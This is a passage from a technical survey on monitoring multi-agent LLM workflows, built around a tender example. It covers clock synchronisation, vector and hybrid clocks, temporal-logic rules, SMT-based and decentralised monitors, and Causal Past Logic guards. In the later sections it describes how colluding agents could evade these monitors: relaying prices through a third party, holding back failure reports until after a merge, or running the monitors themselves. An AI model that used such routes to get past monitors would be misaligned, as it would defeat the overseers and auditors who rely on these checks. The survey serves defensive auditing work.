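Kulkarni, Appleton and Nguyen (2021), in *Achieving Causality with Physical Clocks*, put ε from under a microsecond to several milliseconds, depending on the network. The earlier *Logical Physical Clocks* reports that on the public internet, the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the standard way to synchronise computer clocks, usually keeps them within tens of milliseconds, with occasional errors of 100 milliseconds or more. Google's TrueTime keeps clocks much more closely synchronised by using GPS receivers and atomic clocks, but a company that rents its servers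 may not be able to install them. A clock that loses contact with its time source also drifts. Lamport gives an error rate of about one part in a million for typical quartz clocks, or roughly 0.09 seconds a day.

For companies that share no infrastructure, the higher figures seem the safer basis for ε. With an ε of 0.3 seconds, timestamps would still place b1 before c2 in the tender, but they could not order any send and its receipt, because all the events in the table fall within one second. Real agents are slower, and *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* puts the time between an agent's reading something and acting on it at seconds to minutes. Even a loose bound should therefore be enough to order many decisions, but automated steps such as a file transfer or a bid at the deadline will often be too close together to order.

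### Hybrid logical clocks

A hybrid logical clock keeps timestamps close to real time but never places an effect before its cause. In the version by Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues, each event gets a pair (l, c), where l is the highest clock reading the participant has received so far, from its own clock or in a message, and c is a counter that orders events with the same l.

At a local event or a send, the participant sets l to the larger of its previous l and its current clock reading. If l stays the same, c goes up by one, and otherwise it returns to zero. At a receive, the participant sets l to the largest of its previous l, the message's l and its clock reading. If the clock reading is larger than both l values, c returns to zero. Otherwise c becomes one more than the counter paired with the larger l, or one more than the larger counter if the two l values are equal. The event with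 the smaller l comes first in the order, and c breaks ties.

In the tender, D serves the file with the stamp (0.60, 0). C's clock reads 0.50 when the file arrives, so C adopts D's 0.60 and raises the counter, giving c1 the stamp (0.60, 1). By the time C bids, its clock reads 0.70, which is later than 0.60, so c2 gets (0.70, 0). Sorting by these stamps puts all eight events in the right order. If D leaves its stamp off the file, c1 gets (0.50, 0) and the original error returns.

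However, hybrid clocks cannot be used to check the independence rule. C's bid would have the stamp (0.70, 0) even if C had never fetched the file. A cause always has a smaller stamp than its effect, but other events can have smaller stamps too.

In exchange, the stamp has a fixed size and fits into the 64 bits of an ordinary NTP timestamp. If clocks are synchronised to within ε, l stays within ε of the participant's own clock. One operator's fast clock could still push everyone else's stamps forward, so Kulkarni and colleagues have each participant ignore any message whose stamp is too far ahead and log it for inspection.

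The pair shares one 64-bit field, which software has to decode before comparing events. Kulkarni, Appleton and Nguyen avoid this decoding step by using the last few bits of a normal timestamp, which most applications don't need. A receiver's new stamp is the largest of three numbers: its own last stamp plus one, the message's stamp plus one, and its clock reading with the spare bits set to zero. Ordinary sorting then respects causal order. This would suit an investigator merging logs from many companies with standard tools, but the operators would have to adopt the scheme beforehand.

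### What each method demands of operators

| Method | Instrumented messages | Synchronised clocks | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps with a bound ε | No | Yes, with a known ε | Order in time, for events more than ε apart |
| Vector clocks attached to messages | Yes, at every party on the path | No | Causal order, and the absence of a recorded path |
| Vector clocks rebuilt from logs | No counters, but enough detail to match sends to receives | No | The same, if the investigator has every log on the path |
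| Hybrid logical clocks | Yes, at every party on the path | Yes, to stay close to real time | An order that never puts an effect before its cause |

For the tender, rebuilding vector clocks from the logs looks like the best starting point. It requires little beyond what the investigator already needed to join the records, and B and C cannot defeat it just by leaving counters off their messages. Timestamps are a good supplement because they cover contacts missing from the logs.

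### Earlier, causally earlier and influenced

Someone who claims that B's pricing "came before" C's bid could mean that it was earlier in time, that it was causally earlier, or that it influenced the bid. The timestamps support the first meaning if ε is below 0.60 seconds, and the chain through D supports the second. The third requires that C would have bid differently if B's price had been different, which neither clocks nor counters can show. A causal path implies order in time, but E's pricing could come hours before C's bid with no path between them. A causal path also doesn't establish influence, because C could download B's file and ignore it.

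Time order is perhaps most useful as an alibi, a comparison Mattern draws in *Logical Time*. Suppose C had sent its bid a minute before B fixed its price, with ε at 0.15 seconds. Then no channel, recorded or hidden, could have carried B's final price to C before C bid. Vector clocks cannot rule out hidden channels, because they cover only recorded messages. But the alibi applies only to the final price. If B and C had agreed on their prices the day before, it would hardly matter who entered one first.

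Causal order can also show which version of a file an agent had read. Suppose B replaces `quote.txt` after D has served the old version but before C bids. B's new write has the counters (3,0,0), while c2 still has (2,2,2), so the two are concurrent. B wrote the new price before C bid, but C had seen only the old one.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* calls the general problem stale generation. One agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is still generating its output, and the first then acts on the old value. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the rate of stale generation was 1% on a planning-and-execution task, 35% on a triage task and 100% on an editing-and-review task. The two extremes came from workloads designed to produce them, so these figures do not indicate how common stale generation is in practice.

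The same paper measured how often a stale read that the detector flagged would change the agent's decision. The rate depended on the agent's role, ranging from 0% for an agent that produced its work independently to 100% for one that assessed something. A log would show the same kind of causal link in every case, because all of these agents had read the outdated value.

To test whether B's price influenced C's bid in the tender, C's developer could rerun C on the same inputs, but with a different price in B's file. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one changed bid would prove little. The developer would need the original prompts, the same version of the model, and many runs with each version of the file.

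## Checking a rule against every possible order of events

Causal order and timestamps often leave some events unordered, so even a monitor with all the logs may have to judge a rule without knowing their exact order. One solution is to check the rule against every order that the logs allow. If the rule holds in all of them, or in none, the uncertainty doesn't affect the result. If it holds in only some, the monitor cannot tell from the logs whether the rule was broken.

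### The deadline rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about sequences of states. In LTL, □p means that p holds now and always, and ◇p means that p holds now or at some later point. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds now or later and that p holds at every point before then. With *closed* standing for "M has closed the tender" and *sent* for "C has sent its bid", the deadline rule for C is:

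¬*closed* U *sent*

In words, the tender stays open until C has sent its bid.

LTL describes infinite sequences, as *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) explains, but logs are finite. A three-valued version of LTL handles this by considering every possible continuation of the trace. The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation obeys the rule, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

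The verdict on the deadline rule starts as "undecided". It becomes "satisfied" if C sends its bid while the tender is open, and "violated" if M closes the tender first. If M never closes and C never bids, the rule is broken, because U requires the bid to come eventually, but no finite trace can show this, so the verdict stays "undecided".

Some rules never get a final verdict on any finite trace. Suppose M must publish the winning price after every tender it closes, written □(*closes* → ◇*publishes*). The monitor can never report "satisfied", because M might fail to publish the result of some future tender, or "violated", because M could still publish every missing result later. Similarly, no finite log can confirm or refute an investigator's suspicion that C eventually retaliates whenever B undercuts it.

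Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits by attaching intervals to the operators. The rule □(*closes* → ◇[0,60) *publishes*) gives M less than 60 minutes after closing to publish, so the monitor can report a violation once an hour has passed without publication. The monitor still can't report "satisfied" while further tenders are possible.

For a finished log, an investigator can use a version of the logic that judges each rule as if nothing happens after the log ends. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (Ganguly, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses such a version. In it, a rule that something must eventually happen is broken if it has not happened by the end of the log, and a rule that something must always hold is satisfied if nothing in the log broke it. This suits a tender that is over, but if the log stops too early, the check counts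 an unfinished obligation as a violation.

### Possible and definite violations

A global state is a combination of the participants' local states that could have held at the same time. It corresponds to a consistent cut, which is a set of events that includes everything causally before any event in it. For example, a set that contains C's receipt of the file (c1) but not D's serving of it (d2) is not a consistent cut. An order of events is a path through global states that starts with no events and adds one at a time.

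In 1991, Robert Cooper and Keith Marzullo introduced two terms for conditions on global states. A condition *possibly* held if at least one legal order of events passes through a state where it is true, and it *definitely* held if every legal order does.

Suppose M loses its record of receiving C's bid (m1) and clocks may differ by up to 0.5 seconds. C sent its bid at 0.70 on its own clock, and M closed the tender at 1.00 on its own. The readings are only 0.30 seconds apart, so either event could have come first. If M closed first, the system passed through a state in which the tender had closed and C had not yet bid. But C may have bid first, so the violation is possible but not definite.

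When M's log includes m1, the violation is not possible, because every consistent cut that contains m2 also contains c2. This is true no matter how far apart the clocks are.

Suppose a rule forbids B and C from having sessions open on D at the same time. B's session lasted from 0 to 10 seconds on B's clock, and C's lasted from 5 to 15 seconds on C's. With the same skew of 0.5 seconds, each session must have started before the other ended. Every legal order therefore contains a moment when both were open, so the violation is definite, although the monitor cannot determine exactly when the overlap began.

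*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule one of three verdicts. The rule is satisfied if it holds in every legal order, violated if it fails in every legal order, and "?" otherwise. A rule that forbids a bad state is therefore violated when the bad state is definite, and gets "?" when the bad state is possible but not definite.

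In three-valued LTL, a verdict is "undecided" because the trace is unfinished, and waiting for more events may resolve it. The verdict here is "?" because the logs don't show whether C bid before M closed, and later events usually won't reveal that. Resolving it would take other evidence, such as the lost receipt or a tighter bound on clock skew. If C's developer could show that the two clocks were within 0.25 seconds of each other, the 0.30-second gap would be enough to put C's bid first.

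How much a possible violation matters depends on the purpose of the check. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* looks for what it calls latent bugs, which appear in some legal orders of events but not in others. Engineers want to know about these because the same system could fail in a later run. The paper claims that its monitor reports no phantom errors, but this means only that each reported error occurs in some legal order. The error may never have happened, so the monitor is not sound with respect to actual events. A definite violation seems the right standard for an accusation of late bidding or collusion.

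### Counting orders and global states

Suppose two logs contain ten events each, with no messages between them and no usable timestamps. Each log keeps its own order, so choosing which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first log determines the full order. This gives 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orders. A global state depends only on how many events from each log have happened. Each count ranges from 0 to 10, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 states.

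| Logs of 10 events | Possible orders | Global states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 184,756 | 121 |
| 3 | about 5.55 trillion | 1,331 |

Searching states therefore takes much less computation than searching orders, but the number of states also grows quickly with the number of operators. Ten independent logs of ten events each have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, global states.

Messages reduce the number of possible states and the number of possible orders. If the fifth event in the first log sends a message that the sixth event in the second log receives, 25 of the 121 states become impossible, because the second participant would have received a message that the first had not yet sent. The number of orders falls from 184,756 to 124,130.

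Synchronised clocks can help far more. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* cites Stoller's result that, when successive events are more than ε apart, the number of global states is at most roughly proportional to the number of participants times the number of events in the longest log. For ten logs of ten events each, that is on the order of a hundred states, up to a constant factor, instead of 26 billion.

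Language-model agents usually decide slowly enough to meet Stoller's condition, but their automated steps, such as file transfers, may not.

### Which rules need more than states

A monitor can answer some questions by looking at global states one at a time, while others depend on the route between states.

| Question | What the monitor has to examine |
|---|---|
| Did B's pricing causally precede C's bid? | Only the causal order, which is the same in every legal order |
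| Could M have closed the tender before C bid? | Individual global states, until it finds a bad one |
| Did M definitely close before C bid? | Routes between states, to see whether any avoids every bad state |
| Did C change its price after B did but before M announced the result? | Routes, and how far each has progressed through this sequence |
| Did C bid within two seconds of B? | Routes, and the possible times of both bids |

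The independence rule is in the first row, so the number of orders has no effect on it. The second row covers rules that forbid a bad state, such as the deadline rule.

The fourth row needs routes because a global state does not record the order of events that led to it. If B's change, C's change and M's announcement are concurrent, they can happen in six orders, all leading to the same state. Only one of the six has B's change first, then C's change, then M's announcement.

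Even then, the monitor can avoid listing every order by recording, for each global state, which stages of the rule the possible orders leading to that state could have reached. If a rule has three stages, two independent logs of ten events each give at most 121 × 3 = 363 combinations of state and stage to track, compared with 184,756 orders. Time limits make this harder because the monitor also has to track how much time could have passed.

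The search for a bad state can be done in polynomial time when the condition is conjunctive, meaning that it combines separate requirements on single participants, as in "M has closed and C has not bid." For arbitrary conditions, the search is NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case as the number of participants grows.

### Handing the search to a constraint solver

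Many monitors pass the search to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints. The 2017 design in *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* gives each participant an unknown position in time. For the tender with m1 missing, let t_C and t_M be the readings on C's and M's clocks in the global state the solver is looking for. The constraints are:

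- **Clock skew.** |t_C − t_M| ≤ 0.5.
- **Local states.** C has not bid while t_C < 0.70, and M has closed once t_M ≥ 1.00.
- **The bad state.** M has closed and C has not bid.

The solver can choose t_C = 0.60 and t_M = 1.05, which are 0.45 apart and satisfy every constraint. The violation is therefore possible. If M's log includes m1, the monitor adds a constraint for the message:

(t_M ≥ 0.90) → (t_C > 0.70)

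This means that if M has received the bid, C must already have sent it. Now t_M ≥ 1.00 forces t_C above 0.70, which contradicts the requirement that C has not bid. The solver reports that no solution exists, which proves that no legal order contains the violation. (The paper uses hybrid logical timestamps where this example has plain clock readings.)

The same method can test whether a violation of a rule about whole sequences is definite. The monitor runs the solver twice, first to search for an order that breaks the rule and then for one that obeys it. If only the first search succeeds, every legal order breaks the rule.

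The 2017 experiments used ten simulated processes, clocks within 10 milliseconds of each other, and an average of 1,000 messages a second. The researchers ran the system for one second at a time and passed the resulting constraints to Z3, a widely used solver, on an ordinary computer. In some tests, they checked whether all ten processes, at least five, or exactly five could have had a variable set to true at the same time. In another, they gave each process a 100-millisecond turn with a shared resource and introduced a fault that sometimes made a process keep the resource one millisecond too long.

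Monitoring was faster when messages were less frequent and variables more stable. Raising the message delay from 0.1 to 100 milliseconds added at most half a second. Clock skew had a less regular effect, and for some conditions the monitoring time rose and then fell as ε increased. The paper did not measure error rates, on the grounds that the solver considers every combination and so should not miss a possible error or report one that could not have happened. That guarantee depends on ε being correct and the records being complete.

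If the solver takes three seconds to check each second of activity, it needs three machines working in parallel to keep up with a live system. Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, reduced the computation needed by 85–95% by running a fast, imprecise check before the solver.

This first check goes through events in the order of their hybrid logical timestamps and combines each one with the latest earlier state of every other participant. This method can miss a violation involving a slightly older state that might still have held. Treating each state as lasting up to ε longer catches these cases for many common conditions but creates false alarms. The solver then examines only the flagged cases and removes the false alarms. A parameter sets the length of this extension, so an operator can accept some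 missed violations in exchange for speed.

### Splitting a trace into segments

Solvers slow down as traces get longer, so Ganguly and colleagues split the trace into segments and check them one after another. When checking a segment, they also include events from up to ε before it starts, because these may be concurrent with events in the segment.

The monitor carries its progress from one segment to the next by rewriting the rule. Suppose C must confirm the result within 60 seconds of M's announcement, and a segment ends 20 seconds after the announcement. If C has not confirmed by then, the rule for the next segment is that C must confirm within 40 seconds.

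Clock skew can leave the monitor with several versions of the rewritten rule. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob swap assets held on two blockchains, and Alice must redeem hers within eight time units, before Bob redeems his. Clocks may differ by up to two units. After the first segment, the monitor cannot determine whether Alice has three or four units left, so it carries both versions forward. By the end of the second segment, one version has evaluated to true and the other to false, so the monitor outputs a set containing both verdicts.

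Shorter segments saved time by giving the solver smaller problems, until the time needed to set up each problem outweighed the gain. Running time rose exponentially with both clock skew and the rate of events, but only linearly with the number of different verdicts the monitor had to find. The tests, run on a server with 112 virtual cores, were fairly small. By default, two processes each produced ten events a second for two seconds.

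The researchers tested three blockchain protocols, generating 1,024 sets of logs for a two-party swap, 4,096 for a three-party swap and 3,888 for an auction. The two-party swap had two contracts, each of which could run in four ways, and six steps, each of which could be on time or late, giving 4 × 4 × 2⁶ = 1,024 sets. Among other things, the rules required that a party who followed the protocol lose no assets and receive compensation if the other party abandoned the swap.

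All of these logs came from a single simulated chain, with separate tokens and contracts representing separate blockchains. The tests therefore show how the method handles an assumed skew but are weak evidence about clocks on real chains. Ganguly and colleagues describe the method as sound and complete. They do not give error rates, and neither does the 2017 paper.

The monitor returned both true and false verdicts when the clock skew was close to or greater than the time allowed for each step. Ganguly and colleagues therefore advise against deadlines comparable to the skew. The tender has the same weakness when m1 is missing, because C's recorded bid time is 0.30 seconds before closing and the clocks could differ by 0.5 seconds. A marketplace could reduce the problem by judging lateness by its own receipt times, which need only one clock.

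### Trading certainty for speed

Bonakdarpour and colleagues avoid the solver in most cases by considering a larger set of histories than the logs allow. Their method marks an uncertainty region from ε before each recorded change to ε after it. It then divides time at the edges of these regions and lists what each participant could have been doing in each interval.

The method is fast because it considers the intervals almost separately, without checking that a single history fits them all. It may therefore include impossible histories. For example, a variable that rose and fell once could appear to do so twice, because the same change fits into two intervals. Definite verdicts are still sound, since a rule that holds in every history the method considers also holds in every possible one. But an impossible history can turn a definite verdict into "?".

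An extended journal version of the 2024 paper compares the method with an exact solver-based monitor on randomly generated traces. Where the exact monitor finished in time, the approximate one was 2,320 to 397,000 times faster. These figures probably overstate the speedup somewhat, because the researchers had to adapt the exact monitor to the kind of signals they used, which made it slower than the original.

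On four rules without time limits, the approximate monitor sometimes returned "?" when the exact monitor had a final answer. This happened in 0% to 43% of cases, depending on the rule and settings. But many of the traces were easy, because the values at the start or end settled the verdict. Among the harder traces, the rate was 46.8% to 53.8%.

The approximate monitor did worse on rules with deadlines, which required every p to be followed by a q within one or two time units. When the exact monitor found a violation, the approximate monitor returned "?" in 68.9% of cases for the shorter limit and 75.2% for the longer one. When the rule was satisfied, the rates were 7% and 12.3%. Someone who used the approximate monitor alone to look for broken deadlines would therefore get "?" for most violations.

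Running the approximate monitor first, and the exact one only after a "?" (inconclusive), gives the same verdicts as running the exact monitor on every trace. This saved only an estimated 21.4% of the total time, because the approximate monitor was inconclusive on 32.9% of traces, and those traces accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's running time.

The exact monitor can be very slow even on short traces. In one test, the rule was that drones in a swarm must not collide, and each one-second trace had 20 readings from each drone. Completed checks took between 2.65 and 322 seconds, and two of the settings with four drones exceeded the six-minute limit. The fastest approximate version took less than 16 milliseconds in every setting.

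For live monitoring, Bonakdarpour and colleagues have the monitor wait until ε has passed before it judges any moment, because an event that arrives later could still belong before that moment. The monitor then keeps only recent events and the results that the rule still needs. In their tests with random traces, it processed each new portion in less than two milliseconds on average.

All these methods need a good value for ε. If ε is too small, the monitor ignores orders that could have happened and may report a definite violation that never occurred. If it is too large, more verdicts become "?". *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2016) found that a monitor has to trade off avoiding false reports against catching every violation when the skew is small, but could do well on both when the skew is large. For accusations of collusion,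 it seems better to set ε too large than too small, even though more verdicts will be inconclusive.

### Monitors that return sets of answers

Some newer monitors report every result the logs allow instead of one verdict. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) applies this to running calculations. In its example, the monitor adds two values that change over time. Because of clock skew, the first could be 3 or 5 at a given moment and the second 1 or 3, so the sum could be 4, 6 or 8. An investigator could likewise report a range for how often C changed its price shortly after B did, instead of a falsely exact number.

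Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, look for every moment at which a rule could have held. Their method is for systems such as drones and electrical grids, whose readings change continuously. It works on finished logs and supports a restricted version of signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to such readings. The implementation is approximate and may include moments when the rule could not have held, but it handled up to 50 agents.

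Their ε limits how far each clock can be from an ideal reference clock, so two participants' clocks may differ by up to 2ε. Most of the other papers here use ε for the difference between two participants' clocks. An investigator who moves a value of ε from one tool to another should check which definition each tool uses, since confusing them would double or halve the assumed skew.

Koll and Abbas restrict the logic because two conditions can each be possible without being possible together. Suppose M posted a clarification at 0.80 on its clock, and m1 is still missing. C might have bid before the clarification, or C might have bid after the tender closed. They cannot both be true, because M posted the clarification before closing. To combine such conditions freely, a monitor would have to store which timings support each one, which quickly becomes impractical. An investigator who reports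 several possible violations together must likewise find at least one legal order that contains them all.

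## Monitors that stay with each operator and exchange summaries

Checking the tender has so far required collecting the raw logs of all four parties in one place. Competitors may refuse to hand over logs that contain prices and other secrets. In decentralised monitoring, each operator runs a monitor on its own events, and the monitors send each other partial results instead of raw logs.

### Rewriting a rule as events arrive

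*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) uses a technique called progression, which rewrites a temporal-logic rule after every event into the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, the rule □p ("p always holds") stays □p if p holds now. If p does not hold, the rule becomes "false", which means the trace has violated it.

A monitor that observes only some of the facts cannot assume that the others are false. In Bauer and Falcone's method, it turns each fact it cannot observe into a question about the past for another monitor. For example, the earlier rule against overlapping sessions on D is □¬(b ∧ c), where b means that B has a session open and c means that C does. Only B's monitor observes b, and only C's monitor observes c. The notation prev(c) means that c held one step ago. In this example, both sessions are open at step 0.

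1. B's monitor knows that b is true, so it rewrites the rule as ¬prev(c) ∧ □¬(b ∧ c).
2. It sends this formula to C's monitor and keeps only a placeholder until another monitor sends it a formula.
3. At step 1, C's monitor looks up its record of step 0, finds that c was true, and reduces the formula to "false".

C's monitor does the same in reverse, so both monitors detect the violation one step late. With more monitors, a formula may have to pass through several of them. In Bauer and Falcone's example, three facts, each belonging to a different monitor, must be true at the same moment. This happens at step 1, and the monitors detect it at step 3. Bauer and Falcone prove that the delay never exceeds the number of monitors, n, so each monitor only has to store its last n events.

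Bauer and Falcone compared decentralised monitors with a central monitor that received a message from each of three components at every step. The decentralised monitors sent 24–28% as many messages on randomly generated rules and 4–22% as many on rules that followed common specification patterns. Their average delay was less than two thirds of a step throughout. However, the comparison ignores the length of messages, which can grow as monitors rewrite the formulas they send. The central monitor would also have needed fewer messages if components had reported only changes.

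The bigger obstacle for the tender is that the method needs a synchronous bus, on which every message sent in one step arrives by the next. Cars and aircraft have such buses, but companies communicating over the internet do not. They could imitate one by making each step a minute long. Four monitors would then need at most four minutes to reach a verdict, which is fast enough for a tender that stays open for days. But the monitors could not tell the order of events within each minute.

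Summaries also let the receiver infer facts they don't state. C's monitor can infer from the formula sent by B's monitor that B had a session open, because otherwise the formula would not have been sent. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum, 2018) uses such inferences to save messages. If a monitor that can observe only one of a and b reports that it cannot decide whether both hold, the receiver infers that the observed one is true, because a false one would have been enough to decide. A rival could make the same inferences, so operators with secrets to protect may also need encrypted monitoring.

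### Messages that take an unknown time

*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* allows messages to arrive late and out of order, but its monitors still share a clock. Each monitor keeps a copy of an automaton, a diagram of the stages a rule can pass through. For the deadline rule, the stages are "undecided", "satisfied" and "violated". Each monitor watches its own operator's events, and together the monitors determine which change of stage became possible first. Because they share a clock, C's monitor can report when C sent its bid, M's monitor can report when M closed the tender, and the earlier event decides the verdict.

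The monitors may detect a move to a new stage only after a delay. In the paper's example, the system reaches a new stage at time 7 and the first monitor detects it at time 9. Every message eventually arrives, but nothing limits how long it takes, so the delay has no fixed bound, whereas Bauer and Falcone's does. The paper claims that its method needs far fewer messages than an earlier decentralised method that also used a global clock.

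Mostafa and Bonakdarpour's 2015 method, *Decentralized Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications in Distributed Systems*, also removes the need for a shared clock. Each monitor again has a copy of the automaton, but it keeps a set of possible verdicts when events are concurrent. This suits separate companies better, but the monitors, like a central checker, have to deal with many possible orders of events.

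### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* avoids that problem by restricting its rules to events that an agent could know of. A rule serves as a guard, a condition that one agent evaluates during the workflow to choose its next step.

Formulas combine the following parts with "and", "or" and "not". The meanings are for an event e of agent A.

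| Formula | Meaning at e |
|---|---|
| x | The value of A's own variable x after e |
| @B.x | The value of x at B's latest event that is causally visible from e |
| @B(φ) | φ holds at that latest visible event of B |
| Yφ | φ held at A's previous event |
| φ S ψ | "φ since ψ": ψ held at e or an earlier event of A, and φ has held at every event of A after that one |

If A can see no event of B, then @B(φ) is false, and so is any basic condition that uses @B.x. The formula P_B(*priced*) from the independence rule is shorthand for @B(true S *priced*), which is true if B had fixed its price by the time of its latest visible event.

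Each agent's monitor keeps four things:

- a vector clock, which shows how many events of each agent it can see;
- a row for every agent, with the truth value of each part of the rule at that agent's latest visible event;
- the values, at the same event, of any variables that other agents' rules refer to;
- the agent's own variables, and a temporary copy of the truth values at its previous event.

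The monitor attaches its clock and rows to every message its agent sends. When a message arrives, the receiving monitor compares the incoming clock with its own, agent by agent, and copies the incoming row for each agent whose counter is higher in the incoming clock. It then updates its vector clock and its own agent's variables, and re-evaluates every part of the rule. An old message that arrives late cannot overwrite a newer row, because its counter for that agent is lower.

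In the tender, B's monitor records at b1 that "true S *priced*" is true. The write carries this value to D, and D passes it on with the file. When C bids, C's monitor finds the value in B's row, so P_B(*priced*) is true and the bid breaks the independence rule. C's monitor needs only one truth value and a counter, not B's log or price. The method adds no extra messages, but D has to store the rows with the file, as it would with plain vector clocks.

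The correctness theorem states that, immediately after an agent's monitor processes an event, the value it computes for each formula is true exactly when the formula holds at that event. The proof goes through the events in an order that respects causality and shows that each counter and row stays correct. The main step is showing this for receipts. The receiver could already see B's events from the first up to some point, and so could the sender. Combining these two sequences gives the longer one, so taking the larger counter and its row gives the right answer. Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, has verified the theorem, but not the executable code or the bounds on message size.

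The overhead is small. A code-review guard with four agents took 0.05–0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate scaling test, going from 2 agents to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. The heaviest case, with eight agents and 128 conditions on 128 variables, took about 3 milliseconds and 58 kilobytes. These timings leave out encoding and sending the data, but they are negligible for an agent that takes seconds to decide.

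Writing the rule correctly may be harder than running it. The paper describes a small test in which Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-6 Astra to write guards from short descriptions. One task required a pass to remain valid until a later failure. All three runs ended with a correct guard, but one first placed S outside the @ operator, so the guard tracked the history of the agent making the decision instead of the agent whose status mattered. Codex found the mistake through its own tests.

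### A failure that arrives after the merge

The code-review guard belongs to an agent called the Committer, which decides whether to merge a new version of some software. A TestRunner tests the version and a Security agent scans it. The part of the guard that concerns testing is:

@TestRunner.*candidate* = *candidate* ∧ @TestRunner((*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) S *status* = passed)

The first condition is that the latest visible test was for the version now under consideration. The second is that this version passed and, as far as the Committer can see, no failure or new round of testing has followed. The guard applies similar conditions to the Security agent.

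Suppose the tests pass, and the report reaches the Committer, followed by a proposal to merge. Meanwhile, another test has failed, but the message about it is still in transit. The latest TestRunner event the Committer can see is the pass, so the guard is true and the Committer merges the version. A monitor reading a single log sorted by sending time would have seen the failure first and blocked the merge.

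The first verdict is right about whether the Committer followed its rule, because an agent cannot act on a message that has not arrived. An auditor may also want to know whether someone merged a version that had already failed a test, which the Committer's monitor cannot determine. The failure and the decision are concurrent, so the auditor needs both logs, and timestamps far enough apart to establish that the failure came first.

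An auditor looking for collusion should also ask why the message was late. If the operators of the TestRunner and the Committer worked together, they could hold back the failure report until after the merge. The Committer's monitor would give the same verdict as if a slow network had caused the delay. Comparing the delay with those of other messages on the same connection might reveal that it was deliberate, especially if only failure reports were late.

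Under the deadline rule, C is late if it bids after M closes, whether or not C has heard about the closing. The independence rule is different because the auditor wants to know what information could have reached C.

### Monitors that may crash

Decentralised monitors can also fail without anyone intending harm. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) found that most work on monitoring distributed systems assumed that participants never crash and that the network never loses or corrupts messages. Without these assumptions, monitors may need more verdicts than "yes", "no" and "don't know".

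A rule might require M to acknowledge each bid it receives, but never before receiving it. Two monitors each see part of what happens. Either may crash, and messages may be arbitrarily slow, so neither can wait for the other. Each gives a verdict on what it has seen, and someone combines the verdicts.

A monitor that has seen only an acknowledgement cannot tell whether M followed the rule. M followed it if the other monitor saw the bid, and broke it if neither did. The rule holds before anything has happened, appears broken once a bid is in the monitors' records, and holds again once the bid's acknowledgement is there too. Its status therefore changes twice with one supplier and four times with two. The rule's alternation number, k, is the largest number of such changes.

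For every k, some rule with alternation number k requires at least k + 1 distinct verdicts. The extra verdicts show how much a monitor had seen when it answered, so that the answers can be combined correctly. Four verdicts (definitely or presumably satisfied, and definitely or presumably violated) are not enough for the rule with two suppliers. A set of 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 verdicts is always enough, or eight when k is 4. Operators who plan to combine verdicts by counting yes and no votes should therefore first check that their rule is simple enough.

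### Dividing a protocol among groups

Some rules describe a whole interaction. In the tender, M invites bids, each supplier sends one, and then M closes the tender and announces the winner. Projection derives each participant's part from this global description. C's part is to receive the invitation, send a bid and receive the result, and C's monitor can check those three steps on its own.

ZipperGen, the framework in which Causal Past Logic runs, uses projection to produce each agent's program from one global workflow. When an agent chooses between branches, the framework adds messages to inform the agents that need to know the choice. A company that runs several agents can also project the protocol onto the whole group and use one monitor for it, which also observes the order of messages inside the group.

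Projection can lose constraints that connect groups. If the protocol required B to bid before C, neither supplier's monitor could check this alone, because the protocol has no messages between B and C. Projection can also miss contact outside the protocol. B and C could each follow their part of the tender while exchanging prices through D. The monitors could catch this only if the protocol also covered the suppliers' use of D.

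### Monitors with limited resources and their own goals

In most decentralised methods, monitors share whatever information the algorithm requires. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, instead treat each monitor as an agent with its own rules to check and a limit on how much it can communicate.

One example is a smart home. The kitchen monitor must check that the gas valve is never open while the residents sleep, but only the presence monitor can detect whether they are asleep. The presence monitor must check that the coffee machine starts when someone gets up and goes to the bathroom, but only the kitchen monitor has data on the coffee machine. The two can therefore trade these facts. A program called a model checker determines whether a group of monitors can agree on such trades within their budgets. The computation required grows polynomially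 with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of kinds of resource. A monitor that lacks a fact can report an inconclusive result instead of treating the missing fact as false.

Catta and colleagues report that this trading let the monitors reach conclusive verdicts more often than existing approaches did. It also resembles the tender more closely than full cooperation does, since companies weigh what they share. But the monitors in this framework differ in what they want to check, whereas a colluding supplier wants the check to fail and would judge no trade worth making.

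### When a colluder's operator runs the monitor

All of these methods assume that the monitors follow their instructions. Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum explicitly assume that no process is malicious, and *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* assumes that nobody drops or tampers with messages. In the tender, the suppliers under suspicion would run two of the four monitors.

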